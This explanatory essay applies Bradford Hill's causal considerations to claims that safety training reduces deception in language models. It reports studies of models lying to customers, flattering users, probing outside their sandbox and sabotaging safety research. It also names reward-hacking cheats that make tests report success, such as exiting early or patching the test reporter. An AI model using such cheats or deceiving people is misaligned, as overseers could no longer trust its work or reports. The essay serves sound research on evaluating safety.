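# Bradford Hill's causal considerations applied to claims about AI training interventions

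## Hill's nine considerations and the problem they were meant to solve

The Bradford Hill considerations are nine things to examine before concluding that an observed association is causal. The English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set them out in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture to doctors in London, and they became a standard part of epidemiology, the study of who falls ill, where and why. The historian David Rosner (2015) writes that generations of public health students have memorized them, and lawyers sometimes invoke them in court to challenge an expert witness.

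AI developers now make causal claims, such as that "safety training reduces deceptive behavior" in language models. As epidemiologists often must, they have to ask whether the training caused the change or something else explains the figures. Hill made his list for questions about workplace dust and smoking. Whether it can help here depends on the problem he faced and on how developers train a model.

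### An association and no experiment

Hill was speaking to the Royal Society of Medicine's new section on occupational medicine, a field where the evidence usually began with counts of illness. For example, workers exposed to some dust might have more respiratory illness than other people, by a margin too large to attribute to chance. Hill asked when such an association justifies concluding that the exposure causes the illness. For preventive medicine, the important question was whether changing the working environment would change how often the illness occurred, and he declined to discuss the philosophy of the word "cause".

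An experiment would answer that most directly. Hill had helped to make random assignment a requirement of clinical trials, as Wakeford recalls in *Association and causation in epidemiology* (2015). Under random assignment, chance decides who gets the treatment, so differences between patients, including ones nobody has thought of, tend to even out between the groups. But researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison, and they cannot order people to stop smoking. Hill remarked in *The Statistician in Medicine* (1962) that no statistician could persuade thousands of his countrymen to give up cigarettes as an experiment, and that he therefore had to rely on "Nature's experiments", which are not randomized.

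In observational studies, people who smoke may also differ from people who do not in diet, exercise or place of residence, and one of these differences may be causing the harm. A common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, which epidemiologists call a confounder, can create an association between them. Wakeford writes that in a properly run randomized trial, chance is essentially the only rival explanation left to consider. In observational studies, researchers must also consider biases in how the data were gathered and confounders that nobody has measured. Hill and his colleague Richard Doll reported a link between smoking and lung cancer in the 1950s, and the eminent statistician Ronald Fisher disputed that it was causal. Wakeford suspects that Fisher doubted it, at least at first, because he mistrusted non-experimental studies in general. The dispute prompted Hill to think through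 how to argue for causation without an experiment.

### The nine considerations

*Strength*, the size of the association, came first on Hill's list. Cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. Hill thought there was good evidence for causation in both cases, but smokers' diet or lack of exercise could plausibly explain a doubling. A tenfold excess is much harder to explain this way, because the other cause would have to accompany smoking so closely that somebody ought to have noticed it. Hill did not dismiss weak associations, since few people who carry the meningococcus develop meningitis even though it causes the disease.

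*Consistency* means that different people have observed the association in different places and circumstances and at different times. An advisory committee to the US Surgeon General had found the link between smoking and lung cancer in 29 retrospective inquiries, which look back from the illness to past habits, and in 7 prospective ones, which follow people forward. Hill gave more weight to agreement between different methods than to exact repetition, since a repeat can carry over the original mistake. In an example he borrowed, researchers ask patients admitted for ulcer surgery about recent domestic crises and compare them with patients admitted for hernia operations. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital at once with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off a hernia operation. Every repeat of the comparison will therefore show an excess of crises among the ulcer patients.

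*Specificity* is the restriction of an association to particular people and particular outcomes. Hill's example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, where national rates predicted one, and eleven died of nasal sinus cancer, where national rates predicted less than one. Deaths from all other cancers matched the expected number (11 against 10 or 11), and deaths from all other causes were close to it (67 against 72). All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Hill warned against relying too heavily on specificity, because one cause may have many effects. Infected milk, for example, could spread several diseases, including scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid.

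*Temporality* concerns which came first. An occupation may promote tuberculosis, or people already prone to the disease may choose that kind of work.

*Dose-response*, which Hill called "biological gradient", is the tendency of the effect to grow with the exposure. Among the British doctors he and Doll followed, yearly lung cancer deaths per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for men smoking 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. A hidden cause could explain this pattern only if it also rose with the number of cigarettes.

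*Plausibility* means that there is a believable mechanism. Hill thought this helpful but did not require it, because what seems believable depends on the knowledge of the day. A nineteenth-century essayist ridiculed the idea that a ship's passenger might have caught typhus from the vermin on board, which is how people catch it.

*Coherence* is a weaker requirement. The causal reading should not seriously conflict with what people already know about the disease. The link between smoking and lung cancer met this requirement because both had risen over the same generation, and the difference in lung cancer between men and women fitted their smoking habits.

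Hill mostly used *experiment* to mean acting on a suspected cause and seeing whether the illness became less frequent. For example, an employer might reduce the dust or change the lubricating oil, or people might stop smoking. Hill thought this could give the strongest support of all for a causal claim, but he listed it eighth and wrote that such evidence was only occasionally available.

*Analogy* allows weaker evidence to support a causal claim when a similar claim is already established. The drug thalidomide and the rubella virus had both harmed children in the womb, so Hill said doctors would be ready to accept slighter evidence against another drug or virus in pregnancy.

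### The question behind the list

Hill called these nine items "viewpoints". He never used the word "criteria", as Rosner points out, though most people since have. The difference matters because Hill denied that any of the nine could settle the matter for or against causation, or that any was indispensable. He meant them to help decide whether there is "any other way of explaining the set of facts before us" that is at least as likely as cause and effect.

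The refinery example shows how he meant this to work. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, and until shortly before he spoke, animal experiments had offered no support. But one group of workers had a very large excess of two cancers, while their deaths from other causes were near the normal level. The refinery had also changed its processes in 1923, before anyone suspected a hazard, and no man who joined after that year had developed nasal cancer. Hill could think of no other explanation for all of this, so he accepted that the work had caused the cancers, without a known mechanism or a second refinery for comparison.

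Tests of statistical significance do a smaller job. They indicate how easily chance alone could have produced a difference, and Hill held that beyond this they add nothing to the proof. In his own early study of Lancashire cotton mills, workers tending the cleaning machines had over three times as much respiratory sickness as other operatives and no more sickness of other kinds. He had filled 36 tables without running a single test. (How much evidence one needs before acting was for him a further matter, which depends on what a mistake would cost.)

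The question also applies to experimental data. In his 1962 lecture, Hill quoted the statistician Jerome Cornfield as saying that experiments, too, yield only associations, which may have one explanation or several given what is known at the time. An experiment rules out some rival explanations, but researchers still have to ask which ones remain.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, explains that developers train a model in stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training. A training run is one complete execution of a training recipe, which produces one model.

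Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The model processes web pages, code, scientific writing and much else, and learns to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols, for a text with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + log P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

Each P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, given the tokens before it. Even the fairly modest model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens. Many developers then add a stage called mid-training, which uses more carefully selected material. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a normal part of building frontier models.

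A pretrained model can continue almost any text but may not follow an instruction, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model to imitate example responses that developers supply with prompts. The formula is the same as in pretraining, except that the sum runs only over the response tokens.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs instead of being shown what to write. A person or a program scores the outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely, whether or not the developer had that behavior in mind.

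The stages can also repeat. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and then more reinforcement learning.

Safety training is training meant to make a model behave more safely or honestly. It has no fixed place in the training sequence, and it can use different methods. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) describes several. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Constitutional AI uses feedback generated by an AI system during training. Direct preference optimization fine-tunes the model on people's preferences. Two developers who both report "safety training" may therefore have trained their models in quite different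 ways.

### What developers can do that epidemiologists cannot

A developer who wants to know the effect of some safety training can train two copies of a checkpoint, one with the safety material and one without it, and give both the same tests. The safety training is a training intervention, meaning a deliberate change to how a model is trained, compared with a stated alternative.

*Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) defines the causal effect of an exposure on a person as the difference between what happened to that person and what would have happened without the exposure, all else being equal. If Y(1) is the outcome with the exposure and Y(0) is the outcome without it, the effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Y(0) cannot be observed for any one smoker, so epidemiologists compare smokers with non-smokers and then have to argue that the two groups were comparable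 to begin with. AI researchers do not need that argument when they compare two copies of a checkpoint, because the copies start with identical parameters.

Experiments on training are ordinary enough to be a textbook exercise. In *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), students add a mid-training stage to a small model, save the checkpoint, fine-tune from it, and test the model after each stage to measure the effect. Developers can also return a model to an earlier state and train it differently, whereas a doctor cannot return a sixty-year-old smoker to the age of twenty to live those forty years without cigarettes. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its developers discarded a stretch of fine-tuning after finding an error in how they had split the data, and rebuilt the training material. They later restarted from an earlier checkpoint because the subsequent ones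 showed signs of trouble.

Hill could appeal to experiment only occasionally, but machine learning researchers can use it more often than any of his other considerations. The other eight can still be useful. Comparing two copies of a model, one with the training and one without, can establish that the training changed a test score but still leave open what in the training changed it, whether the score tracks the behavior people care about, and whether the result would hold for another model.

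### Epidemiology in AI research so far

Nobody appears to have published an application of Hill's nine considerations to training interventions, so any judgment of how well they fit must come from reasoning about Hill's lecture and the machine learning experiments.

A few recent works address related questions. Tempest-Walters draws directly on a different part of Hill's legacy, the case against smoking that he and Doll made decades before anyone understood how smoke causes cancer at the molecular level. Tempest-Walters argues that institutions could likewise detect risky AI outputs from statistical patterns, without understanding a model's internals. The proposal is to monitor models already in use, not to change them. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats AI as something that affects human health, so the population it studies is people. *Causality is Key for Interpretability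 Claims to Generalise* (2026) does hold claims about models to a causal standard, but the claims concern the models' internal workings, and the standard is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which separates evidence of association from evidence about interventions and counterfactuals.

The study nearest in method is *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), by the public health researchers Jiang and Colditz. They followed 200 AI agents, built on nine language models, through 18 tasks each, as a medical cohort study follows nurses or doctors. Some agents opened files in their task folder that the task did not require, which Jiang and Colditz counted as curiosity. After doing so, an agent had about twice the odds of probing outside the folder (odds ratio 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55), adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. Jiang and Colditz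 chose not to assign the curiosity, reasoning that an agent told to be curious would be showing obedience. They therefore face Hill's original problem of inferring cause from an observed association, and they caution that unmeasured confounders could explain it. Their design also treats the underlying language model as an agent's genetic makeup, fixed at the start. Training produces that makeup, so the design holds constant what a claim about safety training is about.

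## What "safety training reduces deceptive behavior" claims

The claim "safety training reduces deceptive behavior" is too vague to test. A testable version has to specify the training (the treatment), what it is compared with (the comparison), how deception is measured (the outcome), what counts as one case (the unit), and which models and situations the result covers (the population).

A good example is an experiment in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026). Researchers at Notre Dame, Columbia, Georgia Tech and MIT built KnownLieBench, a test in which a language model plays a customer-service agent. In some cases, the rules entitle the customer to a refund on their card. The researchers first ask the model a neutral question to check that it knows this. They then tell it privately that cash refunds count against its performance record,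 without mentioning lying, and let it talk to a customer played by another model. A third model reads the dialogue and flags false claims. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, lied in 51% of these dialogues before what the researchers call honesty-directed training and in 40% afterward.

### The treatment and the comparison

The training was supervised fine-tuning on the model's own dialogues. The researchers picked dialogues that ended with the customer getting what they were owed, without checking whether the agent had told the truth. When they instead picked dialogues in which the judging model had found no lie, the rate went from 47% to 45%, a change well within chance.

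Either procedure could pass as "safety training". Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, requires that a treatment have no hidden versions with different effects. His example of a badly defined treatment is lowering someone's body mass index. Diet, exercise and surgery all do this but may affect lifespan differently, so the effect of a lower index has no single value. Anyone making a claim about safety training likewise needs to specify which procedure they mean.

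For a recipe, Y(1) − Y(0) is the deception rate with the training minus the rate without it. A trained model shows only Y(1), so Y(0) needs a substitute. The easiest is the model's own score before the training. Ding warns against this with the example of a man whose headache goes away after he takes aspirin, when it might have gone away anyway. A saved checkpoint does not recover by itself, so before-and-after comparisons are safer for models than for patients. But a training stage usually contains more than the safety material, and the rest can change the score too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on ordinary questions and answers with no safety content, and both became more likely to fulfil harmful requests. If a developer mixed safety examples into such data, the score might stay the same even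 though it would have got worse without them.

A second copy, trained identically except for the safety material, is a better substitute. KnownLieBench came close to this by fine-tuning another copy of Llama on dialogues in which the company got its way. That copy lied in 52% of the test dialogues, so further practice at customer service does not by itself explain the drop to 40%. The match was imperfect because 49% of the original dialogues qualified for the honesty training and only 10% for the other, so the two copies received different amounts of training.

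The size of the result also depends on the comparison. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced deception by 77.6% in a model playing someone persuading a buyer to view a house. This figure compares the trained model's deception score of 0.11 with 0.49 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. But the reinforcement learning started from the plain pretrained model, which scored 0.42, and measured from there the reduction is about 74%. Compared with another copy that the researchers fine-tuned on a filtered set of dialogues, which scored 0.25, it is 56%.

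### What counts as deception

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires intent or a false statement. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) disregards intent and counts an output as deceptive if it leads someone to a false belief in a way that benefits the system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition under which a system can deceive by saying only true things or by leaving something out.

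These differences can decide whether there was a reduction at all. Suppose an agent deals with 100 customers who are owed a refund. Before training, it falsely tells 50 that refunds are against policy and doesn't mention refunds to another 10. After training, it lies to 20 and doesn't mention refunds to 40. The number of lies has fallen from 50 to 20, but the number of misled customers is still 60.

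*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) would detect the fall in lies. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says it believes when it isn't pressured to say otherwise, and it classes evasions and refusals separately. This sensibly separates dishonesty from ignorance, but a model can improve its lying score by becoming evasive. KnownLieBench counts any false claim, even if the agent also tells the customer about the option they are owed. Across fifteen models under the business incentive, the deception rate was 21.9%, or 14.7% when counting only lies from dialogues where the agent never disclosed that option.

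Abdulhai and colleagues scored the same dialogues in five ways. One measure was the share of the speaker's messages that contained false information. Another, which they call belief misalignment, uses a model in the listener's role to estimate what the listener believes about each relevant fact before and after the conversation:

belief misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) ÷ number of the speaker's messages

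The study used four tasks, including one where the speaker seeks a donation to charity and one where two agents bargain over a set of items. The charity task scored lowest on false statements (0.17) but highest on belief misalignment (0.51), while the bargaining task scored highest on false statements (0.40) and lowest on belief misalignment (0.36). The two scales are not directly comparable, but a difference in scale cannot reverse the order of the tasks. Apparently a fundraiser can mislead people a good deal with few outright falsehoods. Belief misalignment also correlated better with human ratings (0.79) than false statements did (0.61). A developer who trained only against false statements could therefore report success while listeners were still misled about as much as before.

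It also matters whom the model deceives. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on software work. In some scenarios, the user asks for something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a program has no defects. The model deceives if it recognizes the problem but presents the goal as achievable, which happened about 50% of the time. In other scenarios, the user openly asks for help misleading someone else, for example by hiding a security flaw, and the models helped 64% of the time. Training a model to refuse such requests would lower the second rate but might not make the model more honest with its own user. The benchmark also excludes cases where the model fails to notice that a task is impossible. If those counted as deception, a model that became better at engineering would appear to become more honest.

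Even with the definition fixed, the counting rule affects the result. *The MASK Benchmark* includes a stricter measure that runs each prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies even once. Suppose a model has the same 20% chance of lying on every try. It will lie at least once in ten tries 89% of the time, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. If training halves the chance to 10%, the stricter figure falls only to 65%. For the same change, one developer could report that lying fell by half and another that it fell by about a quarter.

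### Four claims in one sentence

Once the treatment, comparison and outcome are clear, "safety training reduces deceptive behavior" can still mean at least four things, each reaching further than the one before:

1. This training run lowered this score.
2. The recipe lowers the score on average over training runs.
3. The training reduced the model's tendency to deceive, and not only its score.
4. The reduction holds in deployment and in other models.

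The KnownLieBench result is good evidence that the particular models the researchers trained lied less on that test. The change was −11 points (95% interval −18 to −3).

The interval gives little evidence about whether the recipe would have the same effect on another model. The researchers ran the recipe with only two random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the training data. They pooled the two runs and calculated the interval from variation among dialogues, so it indicates what might happen if these two models had more conversations. Even a recipe that works on average can fail in the run that produces the model about to be released. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied seven ways of training a model to agree with itself, using models deliberately trained to misbehave, for instance by gaming the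 scoring of a task. Two of the methods reduced this gaming in 80% of runs, which covered several base models as well as several seeds.

The score could also fall without any change in the tendency to deceive. The honesty-directed training taught Llama to give customers what they were owed, and an agent that has just issued a refund has little reason to lie about refunds. It might still lie as often as before when it withholds something. The drop from 51% to 40% does not rule out this possibility.

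Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates the gap between score and tendency with an imaginary system that runs on two coin flips. The first decides whether it trades on inside information, and the second decides whether it admits to doing so. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, and a test based only on outcomes will count this as deceit, even though the system's denials have no connection to any advantage. Weighting the second coin toward admission would lower the score without reducing a deceptive tendency, since the system never had one. Shkolnikov proposes comparing a useful falsehood, such as denying a trade to protect the gains, with a useless one, such as confessing to a trade that never happened. If a model favors the useful falsehood, that is evidence that the advantage affects its choice. The same comparison could also be applied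 to training. A recipe that reduces both falsehoods equally has probably made the model more accurate, while one that mainly reduces the useful falsehood provides better evidence of reduced deception.

Finally, a real reduction in one model may not carry over to other models or to real use. In KnownLieBench, the rate for a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 21% to 18% after the honesty-directed training, with an interval for the change from −19 to +14 points. That interval is compatible with anything from near-elimination to a large increase. All the customers in the experiment were simulated, so it offers no direct evidence about how the agent would treat real ones.

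### Why the unit is the training run

When a developer tests a model on 1,000 prompts, the answers are not 1,000 separate pieces of evidence about the training, because they all come from one set of parameters produced by one training run. If an unlucky order of training examples makes the model slightly more likely to lie, it will do worse on many prompts at once. Similarly, a doctor who gives one patient a drug and takes their blood pressure a thousand times knows that patient's blood pressure well but has tried the drug on only one person. For a question about training, the 200 agents that Jiang and Colditz followed would amount to at most nine cases, one for each language model.

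With the run as the unit, the average effect of a recipe over n runs is

τ = (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

where i numbers the runs. By training both copies of a checkpoint with the same seed, developers can see both Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0). But nobody cares about the effect under seed 42 in particular, and a developer who wants to know what the recipe generally does still has to average over seeds.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two models, one with safety training and one without, each answer 1,000 prompts, and both lie roughly 20% of the time. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is for each rate

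√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 1,000) = 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points.

For the difference between the two rates it is √2 times as large, about 1.8 points. Now suppose that retraining with a new seed typically moves the rate as well, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With k runs per arm (that is, k with the safety training and k without), the standard error of the difference in percentage points becomes

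√(2 × (5² + 1.3²) ÷ k)

For one run per arm, this is about 7.3 points, four times the figure from counting prompts alone. More prompts hardly help, but more runs do:

| Runs per arm | Prompts per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 7.3 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 7.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.3 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

Suppose the developer finds that the untrained model lies on 24% of prompts and the trained one on 16%. With a standard error of 1.8 points, this 8-point gap is overwhelming evidence of a difference. With a standard error of 7.3 points, a useless recipe would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Both standard errors are correct, but the smaller one applies to whether these two models differ on this kind of prompt, and the larger one to whether the recipe works. The developer cannot estimate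 the larger one from this experiment, because one run per arm contains no information about how much runs vary.

### How much scores vary between runs

The 5 points in the example were invented, but recent measurements suggest that they are plausible. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on each of two general datasets, using five seeds for each combination, and tested every model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. For five runs, a range of 9 points corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 4. Some of that variation came from randomness in how the models worded their answers, and the other combinations varied less. But fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. The study used ordinary fine-tuning, and the results of safety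 training may vary more or less.

Very small models can vary far more between training runs. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters. Its developer trained it three times with the same recipe and data, and the three resulting models failed a 50-trial test 3, 9 and 18 times. At the average failure rate of 20%, chance in the 50 trials would produce a standard deviation of about 3 failures, but the actual figure was 7.5. The developer concluded that two seeds are too few to distinguish a recipe's effect from chance at this scale.

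*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the same discovery on a benchmark of 1,000 items, the same number as in the invented example. Its developers had been comparing training recipes, assuming that running one twice would give the same score. When they retrained one recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points. The benchmark did not measure safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety scores.

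In reinforcement learning, the seed can change the sign of a result. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports three runs with each of two rewards and measures how far the model's behavior depended on its stated reasoning. The three runs with a reward for accuracy gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each result was statistically significant within its own run. A researcher who stopped after one run could have published a significant finding in either direction.

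Researchers sometimes report several "seeds" without retraining the model, because a seed can also control the random choice of words when a finished model answers. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) repeats an honesty test this way, and the honesty rates vary by 0.8 to 4.6 points, depending on the model, even though the parameters stay the same. These repeats make one model's score more precise, but they don't show what another training run would produce.

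Retraining from one checkpoint also has a limit, because it can't show how much results vary with pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared how often 150 small models failed to refuse harmful requests. They attributed 49% of the variance to the pretraining data, 32% to the particular pretraining run and only 19% to the seed used in later training.

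## Experiment and temporality: what controlled training settles

Hill's examples of experiment, such as reducing the dust in a workshop, were attempts to remove a problem somebody had already noticed. He called such evidence "experimental, or semi-experimental". The second term often fits better, because an employer may have no workshop left dusty for comparison, and illness might have fallen anyway.

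For training interventions, experiment should come first among Hill's considerations, because a developer can run an experiment before anyone has noticed an association. Hill listed strength, consistency and specificity first, and in his field they often had to make up for a missing experiment. An experiment usually settles temporality as well, and the other considerations then help to interpret the result.

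Many claims about training rest on weaker evidence, however. Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model, and developers do not always retrain one to test a claim. Researchers mainly use four designs, listed here from strongest to weakest:

| Design | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Forked runs and ablations | The starting checkpoint and, ideally, all later training except one part | Chance between runs, accidental differences between the recipes, a poor test |
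| Withdrawal of a change after release | The earlier model, which users get back unchanged | Other changes made in the same days |
| Successive releases from one company | Some of the data and methods | Every other change between releases, including greater capability |
| Models from different companies | The test | Capability, computing power, data and anything else the companies do differently |

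A forked run compares two copies of one checkpoint, one trained with the intervention and one without. In an ablation, the developer leaves out one part of a recipe to see what it contributes, as Anthropic did in its training against blackmail. Withdrawal ranks above a comparison of successive releases because less can change in a few days than between two releases. This ranking assumes that the tests are equally good, which is not always true.

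### What a forked run rules out and what it leaves

A forked run, in which only one of two copies of a model gets the training, mainly protects against confounding, because the developer, rather than any trait of the model, determines which copy is trained. It also guards against mistaking regression to the mean for an effect of training. Developers are likely to give safety training to a model that has just scored badly. Part of a bad score may be bad luck, so the next score would probably be better even if the training did nothing. An untrained copy retested at the same time would show the same improvement.

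Controlled training still leaves chance differences between runs, which is why developers need several seeds. It also leaves accidental differences between the arms. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the pretraining itself, which few researchers can afford, and compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, showing AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with one acceptable and one misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the filtered model and 9% for the one with documents about well-behaved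 AI.

The fall from 45% to 9% is hard to attribute to anything except the added documents. The cause of the 14-point effect of filtering is less clear. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including passages about sinister non-human minds in fiction, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating text they had kept. The filtered model therefore learned from less varied text as well as less text about AI. Each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and the error bars show variation across eight question formats, not across repeated training runs.

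A common shortcut is to compare a plain pretrained model with its published chat version. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, did this with two models of about 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning to make models please simulated users of a life-coaching chatbot, half of whom wanted encouragement for something harmful, such as drinking. The plain models learned to single these users out and encourage them, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. They attributed the protection to safety training and not to size. The comparison rules out size, but it does not isolate safety training, because the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

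Ablations can narrow down which features of a setting produce a result. Across eleven chat models, Eshuijs and colleagues found that larger models exploited users less in a life-coaching setting (a rank correlation of −0.84, where −1 means exactly opposite order). When a general-purpose chatbot gave advice on similar matters, larger models exploited users more (+0.81). The researchers then made the second setting more like the first in three steps. They gave the chatbot the role of a therapist, then told it outright which users were vulnerable, and finally removed differences in how vulnerable and other users wrote. The positive correlation disappeared after the first step, but the result came close to the life-coaching one only after the third. Because the steps were cumulative, the experiment shows that the three changes together were enough to produce a similar result, but not what removing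 the differences in writing style would have done alone.

Even closely matched arms can mislead if the test is too narrow. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it misaligned on unrelated topics. They saw no such effect in two comparison arms. In one, the same requests were answered with secure code. In the other, the model gave the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These results made insecure code seem harmless as training material when the user openly requests it.

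Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested such models again in *Conditional misalignment*, with seven seeds per arm. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had asked for still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers presented the same questions as material for a class, 7.1% of these models' answers were misaligned, while the models trained on secure code stayed near zero. In GPT-4o the effect was only 0.3%. The original arms were well matched, but the original test did not include the class framing, where the difference appeared.

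### Anthropic's study of reward hacking

In November 2025, Anthropic published an unusually full set of such comparisons in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025). The researchers asked what else happens to a model that learns reward hacking on programming tasks, which means getting a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the intended task.

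The researchers started from a pretrained model and gave it information about some ways to cheat. They did this either through synthetic document fine-tuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, or by describing the cheats in the prompt. One cheat ended the program with a signal for success before any test could fail. Another returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. A third added a file that changed how the testing software reported its results. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training and that were open to these cheats.

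The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also did worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals and about how to appear aligned. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on safety research, including the code for their own study, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The synthetic documents alone did not raise the misalignment scores, so information about the cheats was not a sufficient cause. The scores rose when the model began to cheat during reinforcement learning, and preventing the cheating prevented the rise.

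In a further comparison, the researchers left the cheating in place but added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. Cheating by itself therefore cannot explain most of the misalignment. A better explanation is that, without the added line, the model learned to do something that the context marked as wrong, and this carried over to other kinds of wrongdoing.

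The researchers also tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat-like prompts. Afterward, the model behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which a model works through a longer job with software tools. A developer who tested only conversation would have wrongly concluded that the training had eliminated the misalignment. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts was more effective.

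Eshuijs and colleagues object that the study used closed models and gave few details of their training, which makes it hard to reproduce or extend to other models. Dubiński and colleagues examined a similar repair with public methods and three seeds per condition. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Misaligned answers were about ten times as common when the researchers told the model to answer in Python code, as in the harmful training, but they still made up only 0.41% of answers. In this experiment, the later training therefore repaired most of the misalignment that the tests could detect.

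Mixing the two kinds of data concealed much more of the misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time with the Python instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues also found a limit to inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own false answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for false answers. The model then gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions under differently worded prompts, but 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when the training prompt was present. This was supervised fine-tuning, so the figure may not apply to Anthropic's reinforcement learning.

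### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

When a released model behaves badly, its developer can restore the previous one. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

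OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update resembles Hill's factory examples but was more complete. A worker may still have damage from dust after an employer removes it, whereas OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o unchanged. The sycophancy appeared with the update, and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. Together, these observations are good evidence that the update increased sycophancy.

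They do not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback, memory and newer data, among other things. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company suspected that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The rollback could not test this, because it removed all the changes at once. The new system prompt could also account for some of the improvement that users noticed after Sunday night. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it had no score from before the update to compare with later ones.

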